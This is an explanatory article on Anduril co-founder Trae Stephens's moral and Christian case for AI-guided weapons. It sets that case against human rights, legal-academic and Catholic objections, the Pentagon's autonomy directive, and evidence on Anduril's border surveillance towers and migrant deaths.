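# Critics of Trae Stephens and Anduril on the ethics of military AI

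## Trae Stephens, Anduril and the case for AI weapons

Trae Stephens is an American venture capitalist and the co-founder and executive chairman of Anduril Industries, a company that sells surveillance towers, autonomous aircraft and AI-guided weapons to the United States and its allies. He publicly defends that work on moral and partly Christian grounds, and holds that building such weapons can be a duty. Human rights groups, Christian writers and others object, though much of their criticism is about Anduril or autonomous weapons in general and does not respond to Stephens by name.

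Stephens was born in 1983 and grew up in Lebanon, Ohio. In Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, an interview from mid-2026, he recalled that his family went to the Gaza Strip when he was in eighth grade because his father, who built wooden roller coasters, had construction work there for the United Nations. He planned to become a foreign correspondent until the September 11 attacks in 2001, during his last year of high school, turned him towards national service. He studied Arabic and security at Georgetown University, then worked as a computational linguist for an intelligence agency he does not name, on software that matches Arabic and Persian names. In 2008 he joined Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for intelligence agencies and armed forces. He then moved to Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and became a partner in 2014. In late 2016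 he led the Defense Department side of Donald Trump's presidential transition, and he later sat on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Founders Fund provided Anduril's first funding in 2017. Stephens is still a partner there, so he speaks about Anduril as both its chairman and an investor.

His co-founders were Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual-reality headset, Brian Schimpf, now the chief executive, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen. They planned to develop products in-house and sell them finished, without waiting for the Pentagon to order a design. They began at the border with the Sentry tower, which uses radar, cameras and software to detect and classify moving objects. After a trial on a Texas ranch in 2018, US Customs and Border Protection ran pilot programs and in 2020 signed a five-year contract for towers. Their use still draws criticism.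 Anduril also used the towers' software, Lattice, in its weapons. Lattice combines sensor data, identifies objects and directs connected machines. Anvil, announced in 2019, is a small quadcopter that rams other drones, and a 2023 version explodes. Altius is a tube-launched drone that the company tested with a live warhead in 2023. Bolt-M is a drone that fits in a backpack and carries up to three pounds of munitions. Fury is an uncrewed aircraft that flies missions for the pilot of a fighter plane, and it went into production in 2026. Barracuda is a family of low-cost cruise missiles, the largest with a range of about 800 kilometers.

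In May 2026 investors put $5 billion into Anduril at a valuation of $61 billion. Its revenue had more than doubled in 2025, to $2.2 billion, so the valuation was nearly 28 times that year's revenue. Lazarus (2026) reported in *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout* that Stephens had warned that high valuations and too much venture capital could cause many defense startups to collapse. Anduril continues to expand into older kinds of arms manufacturing. Williams (2026) reported in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* that the company plans to build submarine components at a yard outside Baltimore, in which, according to President Trump, the government will hold a stake of about 40 percent.

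### Autonomy, human control and just war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. For example, a drone might fly over a valley looking for tanks, pick one out and dive on it without anyone's approval. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as when a drone sends its operator a picture of a truck and waits for them to press a button. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an air-defense battery might fire at incoming rockets while an officer beside it can switch it off.

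These terms describe how people use a machine as much as the machine itself, and the distinction between them can be small. The operator of a Bolt-M can specify a target and an angle of attack, then leave the drone to complete the strike. Because a person has selected the target, the drone is not acting as an autonomous weapon system in the sense above, even though nobody is steering it when it strikes. If new software let it choose which truck in a convoy to hit, it would be acting as one, though its hardware might stay the same. The Pentagon's policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, governs the review of such weapons and the human judgment that their use requires.

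Just war theory is the tradition, running from Augustine through Thomas Aquinas, on when a state may go to war and how its soldiers must then fight. Writers list the criteria a little differently. The usual ones are these:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A grave wrong to resist | A country fights off an invading army. |
| Legitimate authority | A lawful government takes the decision | A parliament may vote for war; a private militia may not start one. |
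| Right intention | The aim is a just peace | A state frees its ally's territory and does not keep it. |
| Last resort | Peaceful means have failed or offer no hope | A government fights only after talks and sanctions have come to nothing. |
| Reasonable chance of success | Fighting can achieve its purpose | A general does not order a doomed attack that would only add to the dead. |
| Proportionality of the war | The good in prospect outweighs the harm | A state does not invade its neighbor over a seized fishing boat. |
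| Distinction | Attackers must tell fighters from civilians | A pilot who cannot tell whether a truck carries soldiers or families holds fire. |
| Proportionality in attack | Expected civilian harm is not excessive for the military gain | A commander does not level an apartment block to kill one sniper. |

The last two govern conduct in war, and the others govern the decision to fight. Stephens calls distinction by its older name, discrimination.

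### Building weapons can be a moral duty

Stephens was connecting Anduril's business with this tradition by October 2019, two years after the company began. He discussed it for an hour on the Paradox Podcast episode *Just warfare in the age of technology* (2019). He had just written an essay, *The Ethics of Defense Technology Development: An Investor's Perspective*, and was about to publish a paper on just war theory.

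Stephens still reasons from the same starting point. In Sourcery's video interview *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*, he credits Augustine with a theory of how to use lethal force as ethically as possible. He also argues that "you can't be a pacifist without a government monopoly on violence." He seems to mean that a person can safely renounce violence only where a state stands ready to use it on that person's behalf. On that view, somebody has to equip the state, and those who do it well meet a need that the pacifist shares, which is a stronger claim than that their work is excusable.

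The religious side of the case goes beyond citing Augustine. Stephens describes himself as a Christian, and in June 2024 he preached to a gathering of technology entrepreneurs on faith and innovation. Mother Jones (2026) places him with Thiel and Katherine Boyle among those trying to supply an "apologetic", a reasoned religious defense, for technology that other Christians on the right regard as demonic. Boyle is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has also invested in Anduril, and she and Stephens published an article together in the Washington Post in July 2026. Other Christians are divided, and recent papal teaching opposes weapons that choose their own targets.

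### Precise weapons spare civilians

Stephens places this claim in a short history of warfare. He told Sourcery that weapons grew steadily more lethal for most of civilization, up to the atomic bomb in 1945. In his account, humanity saw what it had made, did not want to use it, and has since moved towards less lethal weapons that hit what their users aim at and little else. He presents AI and autonomy as the next steps. The goal is to "become as accurate and precise as possible" and to take people out of "dull, dirty, dangerous jobs".

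That goal protects two different groups. Sending a machine in place of a soldier spares the soldier. Civilians gain only if the machine, or the person who directs it, also knows whom to aim at, since a missile can land within a meter of its aim point and still kill the wrong people. Stephens's account of just war theory does take in that second problem. He glosses its principles as questions about how good the information is, and about whether the attackers know for sure that their action will solve the problem in front of them. (He files these under discrimination and just cause. The question about solving the problem is closer to what the tradition calls a reasonable chance of success.)

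Stephens is most concrete about how software might improve the information when he talks about sensors. He told Arena that a Sentry tower cannot rely on a camera, infrared or radar alone. The software combines their data to separate the signal from the noise. Anduril uses the same method on the sea floor with Seabed Sentry, a device that detects activity in the water around it. Stephens was describing detection, and he gave no figures for how often such systems mistake one kind of object for another.

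### An accountable person stays responsible for lethal decisions

In a 2023 interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, Stephens said that Anduril's technology helps people make the right decisions, and that an accountable, responsible party is in the loop for every decision that could involve killing. This is close to the definition of a human in the loop given above, but perhaps not the same, since the accountable party could be either the operator who approves a particular shot or the commander who sent the weapon out and will answer for what it does.

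When he described Fury to Arena three years later, he put more emphasis on the commander. He said that fighter planes no longer dogfight and that the contest is over who sees and shoots first. A pilot in an aircraft that costs $200 million or $300 million therefore wants to send cheaper machines ahead and tell them to "go out and find me the thing and shoot at it". The pilot becomes a command and control operator who may give two, five, ten or twenty aircraft a different mission each. Each aircraft has enough autonomy to carry out its mission without remote control, and it sends back what the pilot needs to make decisions.

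Stephens does not say whether permission to fire is one of those decisions. Read literally, the order to find the thing and shoot at it has the aircraft do both, which would make Fury an autonomous weapon system whenever a pilot used it that way. But the remark about feeding back information is also consistent with a pilot approving each attack. His wording has therefore changed from a responsible person in the loop for every lethal decision to a person who assigns missions and receives reports. It is harder to tell whether his view has changed, because he was stating a principle in 2023 and describing an aircraft in 2026.

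### Adversaries will build these weapons anyway, so the United States must lead

Stephens (2021) wrote an essay on this subject, *The Ethics of an Arms Race*. Josh Wolfe, whose firm Lux Capital invested in Anduril that year, recommended it to his followers, saying that if American leadership recedes, rivals with opposed values will take its place.

By 2026 Stephens's argument was mostly about factories. He told Arena that both American parties spent thirty years believing trade would make China more democratic and let manufacturing move there, and that China now has fully autonomous factories that make cruise missiles. He also warned Americans not to be reassured when China plays down its strength. He cited a fable from *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, by the former CIA official Michael Pillsbury, in which a vassal king assures his overlord every year that his realm is weak, until it is the stronger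 of the two.

Stephens cites the 2026 war with Iran as evidence. He says American forces fired about 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first few weeks, when factories were making a few hundred a year, and used up more than half of their Patriot interceptors. They fired some of those Patriots, which cost about $3 million each, at drones that cost $60,000. The latest replacement orders will not arrive until 2030. He argues that Gulf states that have to wait behind the US military for new interceptors may turn to China, which would pull them closer to Beijing. He proposes layered air defense, with cheap weapons for cheap threats, and very large production runs. Anduril is to build 7,000 Barracuda-500 missiles in 2027, roughly ten times the yearly output of Patriots.

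His slogan for this is "The factory is the weapon." Sourcery summarizes the idea as scale as deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses too high. The idea is first an argument for quantity. It is also an argument for autonomy, because a force of many thousands of cheap machines cannot have a pilot for each. Critics of the arms race reply that the race adds to the danger.

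### Elected governments, not companies, decide on their use

In just war theory, this is a claim about legitimate authority, namely that the decision to use force belongs to a lawful government and a supplier cannot veto it. The question became practical early in 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models.

Stephens's comments on that dispute were milder than the claim. He told Arena that he saw misunderstandings on both sides but no cold war between Silicon Valley and Washington. He said technology companies roughly believe that they operate "with relative impunity", while the government believes that it does not really need them, and he thinks both are wrong. As a warning to the companies, he cited Microsoft, which "got smacked pretty hard by the government" for bundling its Internet Explorer browser with Windows.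 He recommended closer engagement to restore trust, and thought the gap had already narrowed within a couple of months.

None of this obliges a company to build whatever a government wants. Anduril develops its products before the Pentagon orders them, so Stephens and his colleagues decide which weapons to offer. The government decides whether to buy them and, on Stephens's account, what to do with them.

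## Human rights and Christian objections to weapons that choose their targets

The main organized opposition to autonomous weapons is Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 civil society groups that Human Rights Watch helped to found. It objects to all such weapons, whoever builds them. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, presents the case at length. The campaigners want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulates the rest. Meaningful control requires a person to understand and actually decide each use of force, rather than approve it as a formality. Such a treaty would ban a drone that hunts infantry but would probably allow a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

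### The campaigners' three arguments

The argument about distinction and proportionality starts from the fact that fighters in present-day wars often wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians means inferring people's intentions from their behavior. Human Rights Watch holds that machines cannot do this reliably because they lack the emotions and cultural knowledge people use to understand one another.

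One scholar tested an AI model that an autonomous weapon could use and found that it would have used force against a person traveling backwards in a wheelchair. The model predicted that wheelchairs would move forward, and more data only increased its confidence. Human Rights Watch also cites a study of three commercial programs that classify gender from faces. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were over 20 percent in one program and over 34 percent in the other two. The study shows that error rates can differ greatly between groups, but because it tested face-analysis products, it provides little evidence of how often a current targeting system would make errors.

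Better technology could answer much of this. Human Rights Watch partly concedes this by limiting one of its claims to "at least at this point", though elsewhere it calls it implausible that machines could ever do the job. That second claim is a forecast, and forecasts about what AI will never do have often been wrong. Proportionality is harder to solve with engineering. People disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge can justify, so nobody can train a system on the right answer.

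The argument about responsibility concerns killings that nobody intended or foresaw. Human Rights Watch agrees that someone who deploys a weapon intending it to kill unlawfully can probably be held criminally liable. Under command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. But an operator who cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do cannot prevent it, and nobody can punish a machine. There may therefore be nobody to convict when such a weapon kills someone by mistake, and the victim's family would also face obstacles in suing the programmers or manufacturers.

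This gap would narrow if the machines were more predictable and kept records of why they fired, or if the law made whoever launches the weapon liable for everything it does. But Human Rights Watch also wants accountability to be fair to the accused, and it doubts that punishing an operator for something unforeseeable would be fair.

Human Rights Watch says that the objection based on human dignity would remain even if autonomous weapons made no errors. Its premises are that every person has inherent worth, and that a killing respects this worth only if whoever decides on it understands what a life is. An autonomous weapon matches sensor data such as heat, weight or sound to a profile without any such understanding. By this argument, it wrongs the person it kills, even an enemy soldier whom another soldier could lawfully shoot.

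The argument from dignity is hard to refute, but it is also difficult to hold. Anyone who accepts it must be willing to forbid a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced. They must also explain why an artillery shell, fired at a map square by a gunner who never sees the victims, does not violate dignity in the same way.

### The precision reply

Defenders of autonomy often begin with weapons that already kill without anyone's decision. Palmer Luckey, Stephens's co-founder, has argued that there is no moral high ground in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from a column of Russian armor. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that killing by machine is new, but mines are an awkward precedent for a company that wants to build something better. Most states have banned antipersonnel mines under a 1997 treaty, though it does not cover mines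 that vehicles set off, the kind in Luckey's example. A drone can also search a whole valley, unlike a mine, which stays where someone laid it.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of its policy on autonomous weapons, gave a fuller version in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. About 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. A pilot cannot control a radar-guided missile after launch, and it may home in on a radar on the roof of a school. Horowitz still thinks such weapons are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. He finds the ethical objections "not that persuasive" if a machine hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a human remains responsible.

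The most careful version of the dispute is between academics. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued that fear, fatigue and bias make soldiers bad at obeying the laws of war, and that machines could eventually do better. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objected that he had compared real soldiers with an imaginary machine. Some of his evidence was thin. A figure of 94.78 percent accuracy in recognizing objects came from a company's own material, and one of nearly 95 percent for spotting guns came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels.

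Schwarz and Renic also raised an objection that better figures on effectiveness would not answer. They argued that the laws of war assume a flawed human agent who can understand what killing means and answer for it. A machine can do neither, so in their view it makes no sense to judge humans and machines by the same standard of effectiveness.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, conceded that corporate claims deserve suspicion. He restated his test that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the laws of war there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may pass this test soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to pass it, or never do so.

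He also denied that the law usually requires deep human understanding. Its central rules, he wrote, mostly depend on things anyone can see, such as a uniform, a tank or a white flag, which is why soldiers can obey them and machines might too. He allowed for exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Poor training data is a problem for soldiers too, he argued, because no exercise can make them truly afraid of dying, and machines can rehearse far more situations than people can.

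Heller asked whether his critics reject any comparison between machines and soldiers or only expect machines to do worse. Critics who reject the comparison must accept some avoidable civilian deaths, while those who expect machines to do worse should be open to changing their minds in light of evidence. Schwarz and Renic seem to hold both views. Heller's argument is stronger on this point, but the present evidence favors Schwarz and Renic. Heller's account of visible signs also fits regular armies much better than fighters without uniforms, the case that worries Human Rights Watch most.

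These arguments give Anduril less support than they might seem to, because Heller's test supports a particular weapon only after someone has compared it with soldiers in the setting where it will be used. Stephens offers precision as a goal but doesn't make that comparison.

### Does an accountable person remain responsible?

Stephens answers the responsibility argument by saying that an accountable party is in the loop for every decision that could kill. Heller wrote that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can trust them, because people sometimes overrule a machine that is right. Heller's defense of these weapons, the strongest academic one, is therefore in some tension with Stephens's assurance, at least if Stephens means that a person approves each attack.

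If he means only that a commander answers for the result, his claim is easier to defend. Horowitz says that American policy and law require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. Human Rights Watch doubts that courts could enforce this when nobody foresaw the killing. But that doubt is stronger for a freak event than for a known error rate. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in one attack in fifty. A commander who orders a hundred attacks can't say which will go wrong, but can expect about two to, and can fairly be held responsible for accepting that risk.

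The rate is hard to know. Schwarz and Renic cite research that found that small differences between training data and the battlefield can change what a system does. A rate measured on a test range may not hold in a city.

A person can also be in the loop in name only. Schwarz and Renic describe work with Project Maven, an American targeting program, in which people might approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Anduril's plans point towards more weapons. Its president, Christian Brose, told the Hoover Institution that the United States had built its military for short wars, with expensive weapons that are hard to replace, and that cheap weapons in large numbers were becoming more important. Unless the number of people grows too, each will have less time per strike, or the real decision will move to whoever launches a batch of weapons.

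Horowitz worries less about drones than about senior commanders who trust their screens too much, a problem researchers call automation bias. A disputed example is the strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the 2026 war with Iran. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir, whose Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. There is no sign that an Anduril system played a part.

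If the officials are right, human involvement did not prevent the strike. But outdated intelligence is the sort of failure Stephens says better sensors and software can reduce, so the case does not settle the argument for either side.

Accountability also depends on whether anyone enforces it. Schneider asked Horowitz what good the rules are if a defense secretary tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general is left to object. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, and would have little to do with autonomous weapons in particular. That answer is reasonable from a scholar of the weapons, but less comfortable for Anduril, which does business with the Pentagon, and for Stephens, who leaves decisions on the use of weapons to elected governments.

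### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its best-known clause requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

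Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objected that neither version of the policy makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. Because the clause on human judgment is about design, a weapon could allow for judgment that nobody in fact exercises. The clause also does not require a human in the loop, because a commander might exercise the judgment once, when deciding to launch.

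The policy does not ban anything outright either. When the revised version came out, Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Developers must instead meet requirements for testing and senior review. He later told Schneider that the directive is mainly about how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Human involvement in a particular attack depends on separate guidance about the use of force and on treaty obligations, so commanders must ensure distinction and proportionality whatever weapon they use. The directive does list the use of weapons within its scope, however, so the division is not quite as neat as he suggested. An aircraft that found and attacked its own targets could therefore be lawful under American policy if it passed review. If Stephens meant approval of each attack, his 2023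 assurance promises more than the directive requires.

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* warned that a Pentagon memo on AI from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The word "apparently" was warranted, because the policy directive itself was still in place in June. On June 5 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

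Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how the Pentagon would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he also drew attention to the "compressed" timetable. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

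Part of the dispute is about what counts as a weapon. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a more modest update. Under the wider definition, Anduril's Lattice might need its own review as part of a weapon system.

### The Christian dispute

Few critics take on Stephens's own use of Christianity. Most of the theological objections concern the weapons and would apply to any manufacturer.

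The Christian objections resemble the dignity argument. In a December 2023 address quoted by Human Rights Watch, Pope Francis said that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects", however complex their programming. He called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his successor, Leo XIV, also opposes weapons that choose their own targets.

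In 2026 a group of Catholic theologians, philosophers and ethicists also filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The moral theologian Charles Camosy discussed the case in The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. The Catholic objection centers on the contrast in that title. Camosy also interviewed Jeffrey Bishop, a physician and philosopher, in *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons*. Bishop came to these questions from theological anthropology, the Christian account of what a human being is.

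Stephens could accept Francis's demand for oversight, and his 2023 remark about an accountable party suggests that he would. He and his Catholic critics differ over what a just war judgment consists of. Stephens explains the just war principles largely as questions about how good the attackers' information is. On that reading, a machine with better sensors can make part of the moral judgment. The Catholic critics hold that information only informs the judgment, which a moral agent must make.

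The criterion of right intention raises the same question. Neither a machine nor an arrow has intentions, so a defender of autonomous weapons could argue that the intention of the person using the weapon is what counts. This argument works well when that person chooses the specific target. But a commander who sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley has only a general intention, and the drone determines which objects are tanks. Much of the disagreement is about whether the general intention is enough. A general intention is easier to accept as enough when the target is a warship on an empty sea than when it is a man on a street.

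Christians also disagree about whether their tradition mainly permits or restrains force, a dispute that predates AI weapons. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops wrote that just war reasoning begins with a presumption against war. The historian James Turner Johnson replied that the classical writers began with a presumption against injustice and thought a ruler might owe its victims the use of force. Stephens is close to Johnson's position when he argues that even a pacifist depends on a state ready to fight.

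But even on Johnson's reading, the traditional criteria apply to particular wars and attacks. A company that builds missiles before anyone has ordered them cannot know whether they will be fired in a war that has a just cause and is a last resort. The same is true of any standing army, and most Christian writers in the tradition have accepted standing armies. So Stephens can conclude from the tradition that making weapons is sometimes right, and perhaps that somebody has to do it. He needs a separate argument to show that Christians should make weapons that pick their own targets.

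## What Anduril's border towers and weapons have done in use

Anduril's Sentry towers are unarmed, but they run the same software as the company's weapons and have operated on the Mexican border since 2018. They provide the longest record of how well that software tells things apart outside a test range and how a customer uses it.

### How a Sentry tower works

When the tower's radar detects movement on the surrounding ground, a camera turns towards it and software classifies the object as a person, animal or vehicle. The system ignores animals. If it detects a person or vehicle, it sends the location and images to Border Patrol agents, who look at the images and decide whether anyone should go. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which operates the towers, describes this process in documents quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. dot.LA reported in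 2021 that if someone walks out of one camera's view, the next tower tracks them.

A human is in the loop in the sense that an agent looks at each alert before anyone responds, but the agent sees only what the software passes on. The agent can dismiss an alert about a cow. If the software mistakes a person for a cow, however, it sends no alert, so nobody can correct the mistake.

Company materials cited in EFF's guide to the towers list a range of 1.7 miles (just over 2.7 kilometers) for detecting a person. One tower with a clear view in every direction could cover about 24 square kilometers, though hills and gullies reduce that. A newer, 80-foot model detects objects more than 5 miles away, giving it over eight times the area. With an operator's help, it reaches 7.5 miles, according to Smith (2026), in *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal*.

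More than 350 of Anduril's standard towers are in operation. CBP ordered over 200 of the tall ones for $363 million in December 2025, and by June 2026 Anduril had delivered more than 40 and was building over 15 a month, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. Many more will probably follow. The government plans to expand from about 800 towers of all makes to 2,300 by 2034, and a 2025 law requires the new ones to have "autonomous capabilities", according to Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026).

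### Deportation, privacy and the English coast

Mijente, a Latino advocacy group, was an early critic of Anduril's border work. In *Anduril's New Border Surveillance Contract With the US Marine Corps & CBP*, Chavez (2019) described a $13.5 million contract to watch four Marine Corps bases, including one near the border at Yuma, and published CBP contracts Mijente had obtained. Her colleague Jacinta Gonzalez accused Anduril of helping to build "the deportation machine".

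The facts are hardly disputed. Anduril says its first deployments in Texas and San Diego led to 55 apprehensions and ten interceptions, and it now credits the towers with identifying hundreds of thousands of crossings. Whether that counts against the company depends on one's view of border enforcement. More accurate towers would only strengthen Mijente's objection, while someone who thinks a state may police its border will find little to object to.

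Critics also object to the towers on privacy grounds. In spring 2026, CBP was seeking permission to put an Anduril tower on a cliff in San Clemente, a California city of 62,000 about 75 miles from the border. CBP wants to look for boats, but the site is 1.5 miles inland, much of the city lies between it and the ocean, and EFF estimates that the camera could see up to nine miles. City officials proposed a lease that would ban surveillance of neighborhoods. CBP refused and offered to configure the tower to avoid scanning homes, but it wanted to be able to follow smugglers who came ashore and went through residential streets.

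CBP has a point, since a tower that stopped tracking a suspect at the first row of houses would not be much use. But residents had asked for a promise that the city could enforce, and CBP offered a setting that it can change itself. The setting does not seem to be new. When Presidio, Texas, approved a tower in 2021, a Border Patrol official said agents could program the towers to block out parts of the city, according to Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security*.

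Anduril told dot.LA in the same year that it does not use facial recognition or collect identifiable information. The second claim is hard to reconcile with CBP's privacy analysis, which describes storing images of whatever the towers detect, possibly for 30 days, and training data that "should not be deleted". A picture of someone on a known street at a known time can identify them without face-matching software.

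The towers are also used in England, where they scan the Channel for small boats. In *The UK's AI Borders*, published by the Migrants' Rights Network, the researcher Samuel Storey counted eight between Hastings and Margate as of April 2025, under a Home Office contract worth about £16.1 million. He calls the result "border apartheid" and argues that surveillance will push people into more dangerous crossings, as he believes it has in the American desert. The Home Office refused to disclose the towers' locations, partly because it said smugglers could use them to avoid detection, which would make migrants harder for rescue patrols to find.

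That answer is closer to a claim that being seen keeps people alive, though Storey reads it as an admission that surveillance contributes to deaths. He notes that a record number of people died trying to cross in 2024, but that figure alone can't show what part, if any, the towers played.

### Deaths near the towers

There is better evidence from Arizona for the idea that surveillance moves people into deadlier country. Samuel Chambers, a geographer at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues mapped one busy corridor there for a 2019 paper on what they called the tertiary funnel effect. They modeled which ground was visible from the towers and how much energy each route would take to walk, then compared the results with where people had found human remains. They found a significant correlation between the position of the towers, the routes people took and where they died.

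None of this evidence concerns Anduril's products. Boeing built the first big network of towers in Arizona and the Israeli company Elbit built its successor, while Anduril's towers are mainly in southern California, New Mexico and Texas. A correlation also can't separate the effect of the towers from the effects of other changes in those years, such as in fencing, the number of agents and smugglers' plans.

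But Anduril's own account supports part of the mechanism. Matt Steckman, then its chief revenue officer, told the Big Bend Sentinel in 2021 that detections near a new tower rise for a few weeks and then fall, with traffic "squirting to the east and west of the systems". A Border Patrol spokesman agreed that smugglers learn where the cameras are. So people do go around Anduril's towers, but whether they go somewhere more dangerous depends on the terrain on either side, and nobody seems to have repeated Chambers's study at these towers.

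The most direct evidence about Anduril comes from journalists. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation, begins with José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico in April 2024, the day before he turned 32. He was within range of three Anduril towers, but landfill workers were the first to spot him. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower.

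The investigation compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. The summary *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026) reports that more than 1,050 people had died within the advertised range of a tower since 2015, including more than 110 near Anduril's towers since 2021. The reporters used satellite images to check that each tower was standing at the time, and estimated whether terrain blocked its view. Most of the deaths were not in blind spots. *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that in a separate count near San Diego, more than half of 138 sets of remains lay in a tower's clear line of sight.

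Chambers worried that people die because they avoid the towers, but these people died where a tower should have been able to detect them. Their deaths show that a working tower nearby is not enough to save someone. The count doesn't show that towers make the border deadlier, because the government puts towers where people cross, and one would expect more deaths there anyway.

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once they are delivered, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed anyone. Both points are fair but incomplete. Current and former agents and officials told the reporters that algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle, and that there were too few agents to answer every alert. Steckman had promised in 2021 that the agency could deploy as many towers as it liked "and you won't have to add staff". That may be true of watching screens, but agents still have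 to drive into the desert to answer alerts.

It is nearly impossible to tell whether the tower or the response failed in any particular death. CBP does not disclose which alerts came in around the time someone died, and it keeps footage only if it opens an internal investigation, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). It does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected people who died. CBP keeps images to train the software, so it could presumably also keep the ones that would show what went wrong.

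Border authorities blame smugglers for the deaths and say surveillance helps them find and save people, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*. Anduril has also claimed "humanitarian benefits" for the towers, in a 2024 statement that MilitaryLeak (2024) reposted. This is plausible, since an agent who intercepts a lost and thirsty person in July may well save their life. But neither the company nor CBP seems to have published a count of such rescues, and the number of crossings detected doesn't measure them. Stephens leaves this defense to others, and when he talked to Arena about the towers, he discussed combining sensors.

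### How often does the software make mistakes?

Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School and a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, questioned the accuracy of Anduril's products in general in a CNN Business interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act*. "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" he asked, adding that you don't really know unless you can test the system.

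A single accuracy figure would be a poor measure of how well the software detects people. If 10,000 objects move past a tower in a week, 20 of them are people, and the software is right 99 percent of the time, it will correctly flag about 20 people and wrongly flag about 100 other objects, so five in every six alerts will be false. Software that never flagged anything would be right 99.8 percent of the time but would miss all 20 people.

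Designers can reduce false alerts by making the software more cautious, but it will usually miss more people. In the example, they might cut false alerts from 100 to 10 but miss four of the 20 people. Border agents have encountered both kinds of error. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) reports that software on earlier towers sent agents out after grazing cattle. More recently, agents described the software mistaking people for cattle.

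At the border, an agent can check a false alert by glancing at a photograph. With the same numbers, a drone that attacked everything its software labeled a soldier would hit 20 soldiers and about 100 other objects. The result depends heavily on how rare the targets are. If half of 100 moving vehicles were military, the same software would flag about 50 correctly and make perhaps one mistake. This is one reason it is easier to justify using autonomous weapons against a column of tanks than in a city.

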